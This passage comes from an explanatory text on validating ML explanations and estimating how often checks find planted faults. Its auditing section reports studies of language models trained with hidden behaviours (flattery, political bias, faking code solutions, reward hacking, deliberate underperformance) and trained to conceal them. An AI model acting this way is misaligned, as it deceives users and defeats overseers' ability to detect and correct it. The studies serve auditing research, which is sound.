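Suppose a surrogate predicts whether the scorer will lead to a refusal, and it agrees with the scorer on 980 of 1,000 applicants. If 20 of the applicants came from Hilltop, all 20 disagreements could be among them. The surrogate would then be 98% faithful overall but wrong about every applicant from Hilltop. The bank most needs the surrogate to be right about these applicants if it wants to know whether the branch affects decisions.

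The lowest possible agreement within a group is:

1 − (1 − overall agreement) / (the group's share of all cases)

If the result is negative, the lowest possible agreement is zero. For a group that makes up 2% of applicants, this gives:

| Overall agreement | Disagreements among 1,000 applicants | Lowest possible agreement for the group of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 20 | 0% |
| 99% | 10 | 50% |
| 99.5% | 5 | 75% |
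| 99.9% | 1 | 95% |

A better test measures agreement separately for each branch, for first-time borrowers and for any other group named in the purpose. It should also include cases from outside the original records, such as next year's applicants.

The most useful cases are applications that break the usual correlation between inputs, such as one from a customer with a high income at a branch where most incomes are low. If the bank's records contain too few of these, it can invent some.

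This test can still miss a group that nobody thought to examine. As with held-out tests, two models can get equal results while working in different ways.

### Randomising the model's weights

A heatmap does not predict an output, so researchers can't test it by counting how often it agrees with the model. For years they judged heatmaps largely by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) instead proposed destroying what a network has learned and checking whether the heatmap changes, as it should if it reflects what the network had learned.

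"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested heatmap explanations of trained image classifiers by replacing the classifiers' weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting with the layer nearest the output. After each step, it compared the new heatmaps with the originals. It also tested networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise the answers, so their heatmaps should have differed from those of normally trained networks.

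Plain gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in each pixel, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which uses gradients from a late layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative values along the way, failed because it gave almost the same heatmaps for a network with random weights as for the trained one. Combining it with GradCAM also failed.

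Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, gave a mixed result. After randomisation, people could still make out the bird in one of the test images, but the pattern of positive and negative values was unrelated to the original. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces images much like some heatmaps, so a heatmap that outlines a bird may look convincing simply because the photograph contains one.

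A method that fails this test is useless for finding faults in a model, at least on that kind of data. Passing shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights, possibly in a misleading way. Failing is also less conclusive than it first seemed, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. In its tests on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed.

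### Predicting the effect of a change

A stricter test is to use the account to predict what a change will do, write the prediction down, and then make the change. If the account includes a 60-point penalty for Hilltop, then changing only the branch code on a Hilltop application should lower the score by 60 points. This test can expose a surrogate that used income in place of the branch code, because the two models would respond differently to the change.

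If the bank has the scorer's weights, it can also make changes inside the network. Besides ablation, Barez and colleagues describe two kinds of change:

- An interchange intervention copies an activation from one case into another. Suppose the bank believes that a certain unit represents "applied at Hilltop". It can copy that unit's activation from a Hilltop applicant into the calculation for someone from another branch. If the account is right, that person's score should rise by 60 points.
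- Causal scrubbing swaps activations between cases that should be equivalent according to the account. Suppose a later unit is supposed to respond in the same way to Hilltop applicants and to people with large debts. The bank can exchange that unit's activations between the two kinds of applicant, and nobody's score should change.

Barez and colleagues also suggest ways to measure how much of a behaviour a circuit is responsible for. The necessity score is the share of the behaviour that disappears when someone disables the circuit. The sufficiency score is the share that remains when someone disables everything else. If disabling the circuit reduces the Hilltop penalty from 60 points to 6, its necessity is 0.9. If the circuit alone produces a penalty of 45 points, its sufficiency is 0.75. They recommend comparing both scores with those of randomly chosen sets of units of the same size, because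 disabling almost any large part of a network will disrupt something.

These scores can mislead when a network has redundant units. If two units can each produce the whole penalty without the other, disabling either one alone changes nothing, so both get a necessity score of zero. A validator who disabled units one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was involved.

The intervention can also produce a mechanism that the model does not normally use. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over this problem. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that some interventions may activate dormant pathways, which play no part in the network's normal operation, and so give a false picture of how it works. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the network. That is enough for someone who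 wants to control a model, but a validator wants to know what the model does without intervention.

### Searching for a counterexample

All these tests use a limited number of cases. For some models, a program can instead search every possible input for one that contradicts an explanation. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, built a tool called XPlainer that does this for boosted trees, models that add up the results of many small decision trees. It works in three steps:

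1. Translate the model into logical statements, such as "if the animal has a tail, this tree contributes −0.0547".
2. Add the conditions in the explanation, and the requirement that the model give a different answer from the one explained.
3. Ask a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of statements, whether any input fits. If one does, it is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none does, the explanation holds for every possible input.

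Their small example has seven trees, one for each class of animal, and the class with the highest score wins. The model classified a pit viper as a reptile. Anchor, a later method from the developers of LIME, explains classifications with if–then rules. Its rule for the pit viper was that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. But a toad in the same data set also meets these conditions, and the model classified it as an amphibian.

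In the model's trees, the pit viper scored 0.0290 as a reptile because it is venomous, and −0.0547 as an amphibian because it has a tail. The toad is not venomous and has no tail, so it scored −0.0445 as a reptile and 0.0079 as an amphibian. The trees used venom and tails to tell the two animals apart, but the explanation included neither feature.

Ignatiev and colleagues then trained larger models on five data sets and checked the LIME and Anchor explanations for every distinct case. The table shows how many explanations had a counterexample.

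| Data set | What the model predicts | LIME | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Whether a person earns over $50,000 a year | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| Lending | Whether a loan will go bad | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Recidivism | Whether a released prisoner will reoffend | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant will reoffend | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| German | Whether a person is a good credit risk | 85.3% | 99.7% |

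Most of the explanations left out an input that could change the model's answer. On the German credit data, Anchor's explanations named 2.2 inputs on average, while even the shortest explanations with no counterexample named 6.3. On the lending data, the averages were 1.3 and 1.4, which probably explains why Anchor did so well there.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME and Anchor, which are local methods, but it shows how often their explanations fail as general rules.

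A counterexample may also be an input that could never occur. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, noted that the solver considers every combination of values, realistic or not, so it might refute an explanation with someone recorded as both a husband and unmarried. They therefore extracted rules from the data, such as "a husband is married", and limited the solver to inputs that satisfy them. With these rules, the estimated correctness of LIME, Anchor and SHAP (a widely used way of calculating Shapley values) can improve significantly. But a rule that holds throughout the records may have exceptions among future applicants, so a validator should read the rules before relying on them.

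The bank can use the same approach to test a statement about its whole scorer. It would use the solver to search for two applications that differ only in the branch code and have scores more than 1 point apart. If the solver shows that no such pair exists, the bank has proved that the scorer meets its expectation about branches. The bank needs full access to the model and a translation of it that the solver can handle in a reasonable time. Compact proofs use a similar guarantee to measure faithfulness for small neural networks.

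### Questions that attributions cannot answer

Some explanation methods cannot answer certain questions about a model, however carefully someone applies them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods that divide an output among the inputs and have two properties:

- They are complete, meaning that the inputs' shares add up to the difference between this output and the average output for some comparison group.
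- They are linear, meaning that if the model just adds up a separate contribution from each input, each share depends only on that input's own contribution.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. These properties make each share depend on how the model treats people far from the case in question, even though they sound desirable.

Suppose a bank's scorer uses only debt. Half the applicants owe 10,000 and score 10, and the other half owe 50,000 and score 30, so the average score is 20. For anyone who owes 50,000, debt gets a share of 30 − 20 = +10. This doesn't show that more debt would raise their score, because the calculation never used the score of anyone who owes 49,000 or 51,000. The score could be rising at 50,000, or it could have peaked at 45,000 and be falling, and the share would be +10 either way.

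Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone choosing between two possibilities, such as whether the score responds to small changes in debt or not. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response when there is one, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none. Both refer to the model that is hardest for the user to judge. For any way of deciding from the input's share alone, they proved that:

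specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 50% each, and always reporting a response gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. The theorem means that no rule based on the shares is guaranteed to do better than guesses like these.

The proof assumes that the comparison group includes values outside the range the user is asking about, and that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

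This result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP will mislead the bank about its own scorer. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight standard data sets, including one on credit approval, with ten networks for each. They tested how well each method could be used to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

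One way around the theorem is to use a simpler type of model, since most of these methods describe a linear model correctly. Another is to ask only about the effects of very small changes, which gradients can measure.

The most practical reply is to decide exactly what one wants to know and test it directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs of a model are enough to check whether it responds to any of ten inputs, such as the pixels of a watermark. The check never reports a response that isn't there, and it detects a real one more than 90% of the time. The calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. Trying every branch for every applicant requires no such assumption and takes only 10,000 runs for ten branches and 1,000 applicants.

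### When several accounts fit the same network

Looking inside the network avoids the problem with attributions, but more than one account may pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and accept either.

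The network had two middle layers of three units each, so the researchers could try every possible circuit. They ran each one without the rest of the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit by matching its units' activations to logical steps, such as AND or OR. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like the steps of each. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. By the usual standards of the field, a researcher could have published any of these accounts as the explanation, though most of them contradict one another.

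Larger networks had more interpretations, with the median rising from 38 for networks with two units in each middle layer to 910,000 for those with five. The median fell when the researchers trained a network on several tasks at once, perhaps because this left less spare capacity, but it stopped falling at about four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

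Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies:

- People may not need a single true account if the one they have lets them predict and control the model.
- Stricter tests could rule out many of the accounts. For example, researchers could require an account to cover all of the network's internal states and to show that any part it leaves out has no effect. Running a circuit on its own does not show that the full network relies on it.
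- Researchers could require an account to pass several kinds of test. Preferring the simplest account is not enough, because many were about equally simple.
- The networks were toys, and the problem might disappear in large models. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but say that someone would have to show why it disappears.

*Evaluating Explanations* gives some criteria for choosing between rival accounts. A good account makes predictions that could fail, succeeds on data its authors did not have when they wrote it, and is hard to adjust when a prediction turns out wrong. "Hilltop applicants get 60 extra points" easily meets the first criterion, but "The scorer weighs many factors together" fails it because almost any result would fit.

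The number of possible accounts matters less to the bank than whether they differ on anything in its expectation list. If two accounts place the Hilltop penalty in different units but both include it, the bank can answer its question without choosing between them. If only one includes the penalty, the bank can find out which is wrong by changing the branch code. Differences are more serious when they concern something the bank cannot easily test, such as how the scorer would behave in a recession.

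### Judging the evidence as a whole

Every test can miss something, so Barez and colleagues propose judging explanations of a network's internal workings on five dimensions. The loan scorer examples are invented.

| Dimension | What it measures | Example for the loan scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the importance given to each part matches its measured effect | Compare each unit's importance with the change in score when the bank replaces its activation. |
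| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the named parts account for | Count how many Hilltop applicants' scores change when the bank disables the proposed circuit. |
| Stability | Whether the findings survive changes that should not matter | Repeat the analysis with a different random seed. |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it | Disable the circuit, then everything else, and check that the circuit has little effect on other applicants. |
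| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation | Ask loan officers to predict new applicants' scores with and without it. |

An account can do well on one dimension and badly on another. An edge detector, for example, ignores the model, which makes it perfectly stable but useless as an explanation. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend reporting all five results along with the failures. They admit that the thresholds for success have little theory behind them and that measuring everything may take too many resources in large studies. Their framework is most useful as a list of evidence to ask for, since a validator cannot simply add up the five results to get a verdict.

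Haufe and colleagues think the trouble starts earlier, because developers of explanation methods rarely define what a correct explanation would be. LIME's developers, for example, did not specify which features it ought to highlight, so whatever it highlights counts as important by definition. Haufe and colleagues want developers to find out what users need to know and turn that into a formal problem before designing a method. Developers should then analyse the method mathematically and test it on artificial data with known right answers. They should work on other qualities, such as robustness, only after that.

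The bank could apply this to its own account by writing down a definition such as:

|predicted change in score − actual change in score| ≤ 1 point, for every applicant and every change of branch

An account that meets this definition is correct about the direct effect of the branch code, and anyone with access to the scorer can check it. The definition does not cover the effect of income or any other question the bank might have. Haufe and colleagues expect different users to need different definitions, and they acknowledge that nobody can formally prove a definition captures what its users meant. They recommend that people from several professions agree on the definition. At the bank, for example, a branch manager might be the only person who knows that city branches include the housing allowance.

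## How often the check finds a planted fault

A validator can test an account carefully without knowing how well the whole procedure finds faults. In ordinary use, nobody has a complete list of a model's faults, so nobody can count the ones a check missed. Researchers therefore run planted-fault experiments, in which they build a known fault into a model and count how often a method or a person finds it.

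The bank could run such an experiment itself by training 20 scorers, giving ten of them a 60-point penalty for the Hilltop branch, and handing all 20 to validators who don't know which are which. If the validators find the penalty in seven of the ten faulty scorers, their detection rate is 70%. If they also report a branch penalty in two of the ten sound scorers, their false-alarm rate is 20%. The experiment needs sound scorers because a validator who reported a fault every time would have a detection rate of 100%.

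Experiments with planted faults give the most direct evidence on whether explanations work as validation. A faithfulness test can show that an explanation matches the model, but someone may read a faithful explanation and overlook the fault in it. The main weakness of these experiments is that planted faults may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones.

### Shortcuts planted in image models

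In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in networks that classify X-rays of hands by stage of bone development, X-rays of knees by severity of arthritis, and photographs of dogs by breed. The shortcuts were a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. Each time, they added the shortcut to the training images of only one class, such as hands of children before puberty.

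The researchers tested whether a network had learned the shortcut by adding the shortcut to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the class with the shortcut, and as sound if fewer than 10% moved for every shortcut and class.

They then compared heatmaps using a standard score for how alike two images look, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across four heatmap methods for the hand X-rays.

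| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on an image with the shortcut, against an ideal heatmap that marks only the shortcut | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Faulty network against sound network, on images without the shortcut | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Faulty network against sound network, on images with the shortcut | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

A useful method would score high in the first row and low in the other two. The heatmaps marked the tag when the image contained one, but they hardly marked the blur. They also gave false alarms on tagged images, where the sound networks' heatmaps scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the ideal heatmap although these networks ignored the tag.

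The middle row represents a validator who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert the validator. Their scores support this less clearly than the researchers suggest, since three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag, which is weak similarity by their own guide. The faulty network's heatmaps did look different, but a validator who has only that network has nothing to compare them with.

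They also tried TCAV, which measures how strongly a network's output for a class responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied examples of them, and it was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, the results gave no sign that anything was wrong.

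### Whether people rejected the faulty models

The same researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible shortcuts. Participants saw heatmaps, TCAV results, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or only the predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

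| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV results | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV results rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, each kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. That drop is useful if a doubtful validator then runs more tests, but it would not stop a hospital from using the model. The influential training images lowered the sound model's rating by just as much, so they seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

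### Signs that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. Heatmaps they made from pure noise scored 0.965 when compared with the ideal heatmap, while perfect heatmaps scored 1.

They replaced the human reader with a classifier, in four steps:

1. Train 100 networks that use a certain shortcut and 100 that don't.
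2. Generate explanations from 70 networks of each kind.
3. Train a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether the network behind it uses the shortcut.
4. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 networks.

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The networks identified simple computer-generated shapes from two collections, and the shortcuts were a small square, a stripe and random noise. The table gives the range across the three shortcuts.

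| Type of explanation | Correct on dSprites | Correct on 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts extracted from the network | 71–74% | 57–72% |

So the explanations contained a lot of information about the fault. On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on heatmaps of images that had no shortcut and belonged to a class unconnected with it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that would let a person detect the fault.

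This only partly contradicts the earlier study. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each shortcut, using explanations from 70 networks known to use it, so somebody had to know about the fault already. To find the Hilltop penalty this way, the bank would have to train dozens of scorers that have it. If the bank suspected the branch enough to do that, it could change the branch code and look at the score instead.

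Heatmaps may also mark a shortcut for reasons unrelated to the network. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it helped predict the class. In a second version, half of each had the watermark, so it did not help. A third version had no watermarks.

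The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.92 on similar images and fell to 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs.

The researchers then applied five heatmap methods. When a test image had a watermark, the pixels in that area received about twice the average importance, whichever version the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The heatmaps assigned more importance to the watermark for networks trained without watermarks than for the others.

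As in the 2018 sanity checks, a simple edge-detection filter produced much the same pictures as the methods did. When the researchers reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had high values, some methods assigned less importance to the watermark than to its surroundings, although the networks classified the images just as well. The methods seem to respond mostly to how much a feature stands out, or even to how large its pixel values are.

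Clark and colleagues want others to re-examine earlier successes, including the discovery of the copyright tag on the horse photographs. The editing test showed that the classifier did use the tag as a shortcut, but a heatmap might have highlighted the tag just as brightly if the classifier had ignored it.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Clark and colleagues also found that importance was consistently a little higher when the watermark had been informative. A classifier trained on explanations from many networks could detect differences too small for a person to see in one heatmap.

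### Finding and repairing shortcuts

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into groups for a person to inspect, on nine versions of five image collections. They deliberately made the conditions hard. In eight of the versions they used 1,000 images, of which only ten had the rarest combination of class and shortcut.

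Ordinary testing on these data did not reveal the fault. In one version, the task was to judge the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background nearly always predicted the answer. The network was right on 97.5% of the validation images, which had the same pattern, but on only 51.1% when all combinations of square and background brightness were equally common.

SpRAy gave usable results for five of the nine versions. It separated bright and dark backgrounds almost perfectly. For photographs of faces with a watermark of varying opacity, it worked on only one of two versions, and even there only 20% of the images it put in one rare group belonged in it. It failed on both versions of a task in which the shortcut was the person's gender, often grouping the photographs by background colour instead. On one set of tissue images, it picked out a black bar that covered part of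 a few pictures. These results counted as failures, but the background colour and the bar may have been real shortcuts that nobody had planted, which would be useful to find in an actual audit.

Automatic grouping almost never worked. Delzer and Bender had to pick out the groups by eye, after trying many settings, and they knew what they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results.

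Explanations worked better for repair. The most successful method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, alters an image slightly until the network changes its answer. Suppose a network that should recognise smiles changes its answer when the watermark gets bolder but the mouth stays the same. A teacher then labels the altered image "not smiling", and the network trains on it. This method gave the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine versions. On one version of the watermarked faces, accuracy rose from 51.3% to 79.6%.

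However, the teacher in these experiments was another network, trained on balanced data, and a bank rarely has such a network. Bender also helped develop the method. On one version of the tissue images, the method left accuracy unchanged at 75.4%.

### Auditing language models

Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a list of patterns, to look for shortcuts inside networks. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), sparse autoencoders have shown promise when the shortcut is simple, but often find nothing when the data differ from the training data.

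With language models, the planted fault is usually a tendency in the model's behaviour. In an auditing game, researchers train a model with a hidden fault, and teams who don't know what the fault is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, using a model that had learned to pursue high scores from its training process in unintended ways and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the fault, but with so few teams, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

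Games with human investigators are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer cannot play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator and a much larger set of models. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models. The behaviours included flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and passing off fake solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers also trained the models not to admit the behaviour.

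The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was one of Anthropic's smaller models from 2025 and was instructed to find the planted behaviour. It could always chat with the model, and in most settings it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), it had to give ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and tool setting, and each success rate is based on 896 runs.

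| What the investigator had | Looks inside the model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | No | 35.5% |
| Chat and many varied texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Chat and many simulated user messages | No | 53.2% |
| Chat and records from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Chat and a change to the activations meant to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

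The five tools that look inside a model raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On comparable models that had learned from example conversations, success stayed at about 34%. On models trained more strongly not to admit the behaviour, the tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

The type of model mattered as much as the tool. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group. The average across tools was 22.2% on the hardest group, where no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A single figure such as 58% therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers included.

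One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws that regulate AI. On one model, the investigator found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone. A sparse autoencoder showed patterns related to AI governance and criticism of government, after which the investigator asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in eight runs. But with each of two of the tools that don't look inside the model, the investigator found it in 15 runs.

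The investigator often failed to use the tools and useful evidence it had. For the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder found patterns related to programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about code and missed the behaviour. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the simplest text-continuation tool, the investigator never used it. The honesty tool hindered the investigator because the altered models often produced false confessions, which it wasted time pursuing. A human validator could make the same mistakes, so someone evaluating an explanation method should measure whether people using it find the model's faults, as well as whether it produces relevant evidence.

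A planted fault can also be weaker than its makers intended. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) examined 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. To qualify for the experiment, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and at least 20 percentage points more often than the unmodified Qwen3-14B after allowing for chance. Only seven qualified. The paper's method, which retrains a limited number of the model's parameters, worked on all seven.

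This does not undermine the main AuditBench results, because the larger models all showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. But seven successes on models selected for clear behaviour are weak evidence that the check would find subtler faults.

### How people read explanations of faulty models

Researchers were concerned about human readers before these audits. Kaur and colleagues reported in 2020 that data scientists trusted tools for interpreting models too much. In a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, published in 2021, people worked with simple linear models of house prices. According to Adebayo and colleagues' summary, participants found it hard to identify the models' mistakes even when they could see the coefficients.

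More recent studies suggest the content and design of an explanation make a large difference. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) showed people explanations of biased loan models, using the displays of six existing tools. The better people understood a model, the less they trusted it, which is the right response to a biased model. To test whether noticing the bias caused the loss of trust, the researchers ran further experiments in which they made the model fairer or changed how visible the bias was.

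Other information can have the opposite effect. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), 83 people saw explanations of a discriminatory model's decisions about bar exam candidates. One group saw the candidate's profile, the decision and basic facts about where the model came from. A second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy, and a third saw even more material. The researchers found that these additions led people to support the model without good reason. Validation reports usually contain plenty of this material, so it may help to give reviewers the account of how the model works before the accuracy figures.

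People sometimes notice a fault without much help. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), 46 people used two disease-screening tools, one of them trained on unbalanced data. They kept their own correct answers more often when the unbalanced tool disagreed with them than when the other tool did. The imbalance seemed to affect their behaviour more than the explanations did.

Readers may also misjudge how much they have understood. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a study of a tool for assessing fairness, some participants hurried through the tutorial, and several of them overestimated their understanding. The review *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites evidence that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without judging what the explanation contains.

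*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that explanations can increase overreliance, but reduce it when checking the system's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the system's recommendation also reduces overreliance. For the bank, this favours explanations that lead to a quick test. A reader can easily check "Hilltop adds 60 points" by changing one field, but with a page of importance scores they must first decide what to check.

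### What a clean result is worth

If the bank's check finds nothing, how much that should reassure the bank depends on how common faults were to begin with and what share of them the check finds.

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 200 have a fault, and a check that finds 58% of faults and never gives a false alarm. The check finds 116 of the faulty models and misses 84. The 800 sound models also come out clean, so 884 models have a clean result and 84 of these are faulty. The chance of a fault has fallen from 20% to 84/884, or about 9.5%. In general:

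chance of a fault after a clean result = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Here p is the share of models with a fault and s is the detection rate. The table uses detection rates from AuditBench only as illustrations.

| Detection rate | If 5% of models have a fault | If 20% do | If 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.2% | 3.9% | 16.3% | 43.8% |
| 35.5% | 3.3% | 13.9% | 39.2% |
| 58.0% | 2.2% | 9.5% | 29.6% |
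| 86.6% | 0.7% | 3.2% | 11.8% |

If one model in five is faulty, a clean result from the best tool overall roughly halves the risk that the model is faulty. A check would have to find about 96% of faults to bring that risk from 20% to below 1%.

Repeating the same check helps less than it would if the runs were independent, because some faults are consistently harder to find than others. If each run had an independent 58% chance of finding any fault, two clean runs would reduce the risk from 20% to 4.2%. If the check always found the same 58% of faults and missed the rest, a second run would add nothing. With chat alone, the AuditBench investigator found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. A different kind of check is more likely to catch what the first one missed. With Petri's records, for example, the investigator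 found the deferring habit in 41 of 64 runs, even though the records lowered its success overall.

The AuditBench rates cannot be used directly in this formula for a real model. All 56 models had a planted fault, and the investigator knew there was a fault to find. It always gave ten guesses, so it never returned a clean result and would not have done so for a sound model either. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, however many were wrong. The success rates therefore don't measure false alarms.

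False alarms make both a failed check and a clean result less informative. Suppose the check finds 58% of faults but also reports a fault in 30% of sound models. Then 356 of the 1,000 models would fail the check, but only 116 of these (33%) would be faulty. Of the 644 with a clean result, 84 (13%) would be faulty. If the check reported faults in sound models as often as in faulty ones, a clean result would leave the risk unchanged at 20%.

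The planted behaviours may also differ from the faults that matter in practice. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they trained each behaviour into the model directly, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually in ordinary training. The original Llama model also had quirks, so a guess scored as wrong could have described a real fault.

The bank would do better to measure its own rates with the 20 scorers, although ten faulty ones are too few to measure the detection rate precisely. Even if the validators found the Hilltop penalty in all ten and raised no false alarms, the true detection rate could be as low as 74% (with 95% confidence). If one scorer in five had such a penalty, the chance that a scorer had one despite a clean result could then be as high as about 6%. This figure would apply only to penalties of that kind and size, and only if the validators worked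 as carefully on the real scorer as they did in the experiment.

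## Comparing the account with the purpose and reaching a verdict

Once the bank has a tested account of its scorer, it knows what the scorer does, but it still has to decide whether that is acceptable. For example, adding 60 points for Hilltop is a fault only because the bank decided to judge people by their own finances. The judgement is harder when the account contains something nobody expected.

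### Why a description does not settle the matter

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish two properties that make models hard to evaluate. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so numerous and entangled that nobody can work through them. It is nonintuitive when people can read a rule but cannot see why it would hold. They borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, in which a company chooses which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast. Anyone can understand this rule, but why it works is baffling.

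A global account makes a model less inscrutable, but Selbst and Barocas argue that this is often not enough to judge it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An error rate does not show whether a model's rules are sound and acceptable, so someone has to evaluate the rules themselves.
2. People usually do this by intuition. They accept a rule if they can think of a sensible reason for it, and distrust it if they cannot.
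3. Intuition works well only when a rule is obviously right or obviously wrong.
4. People value machine learning largely because it finds patterns they would never have thought of. Many of these are neither obviously right nor obviously wrong, just strange.
5. An account of a strange rule therefore does not show whether the rule is justified.
6. To judge it, evaluators must also ask why the model has this rule, which includes asking how and why its developers built the model.

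The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records was an easy case, because any doctor could see that something was wrong. Selbst and Barocas imagine that the model had relied on skin cancer instead. Even an expert could not readily explain a link between skin cancer and pneumonia, but dismissing the pattern for that reason alone would be a mistake.

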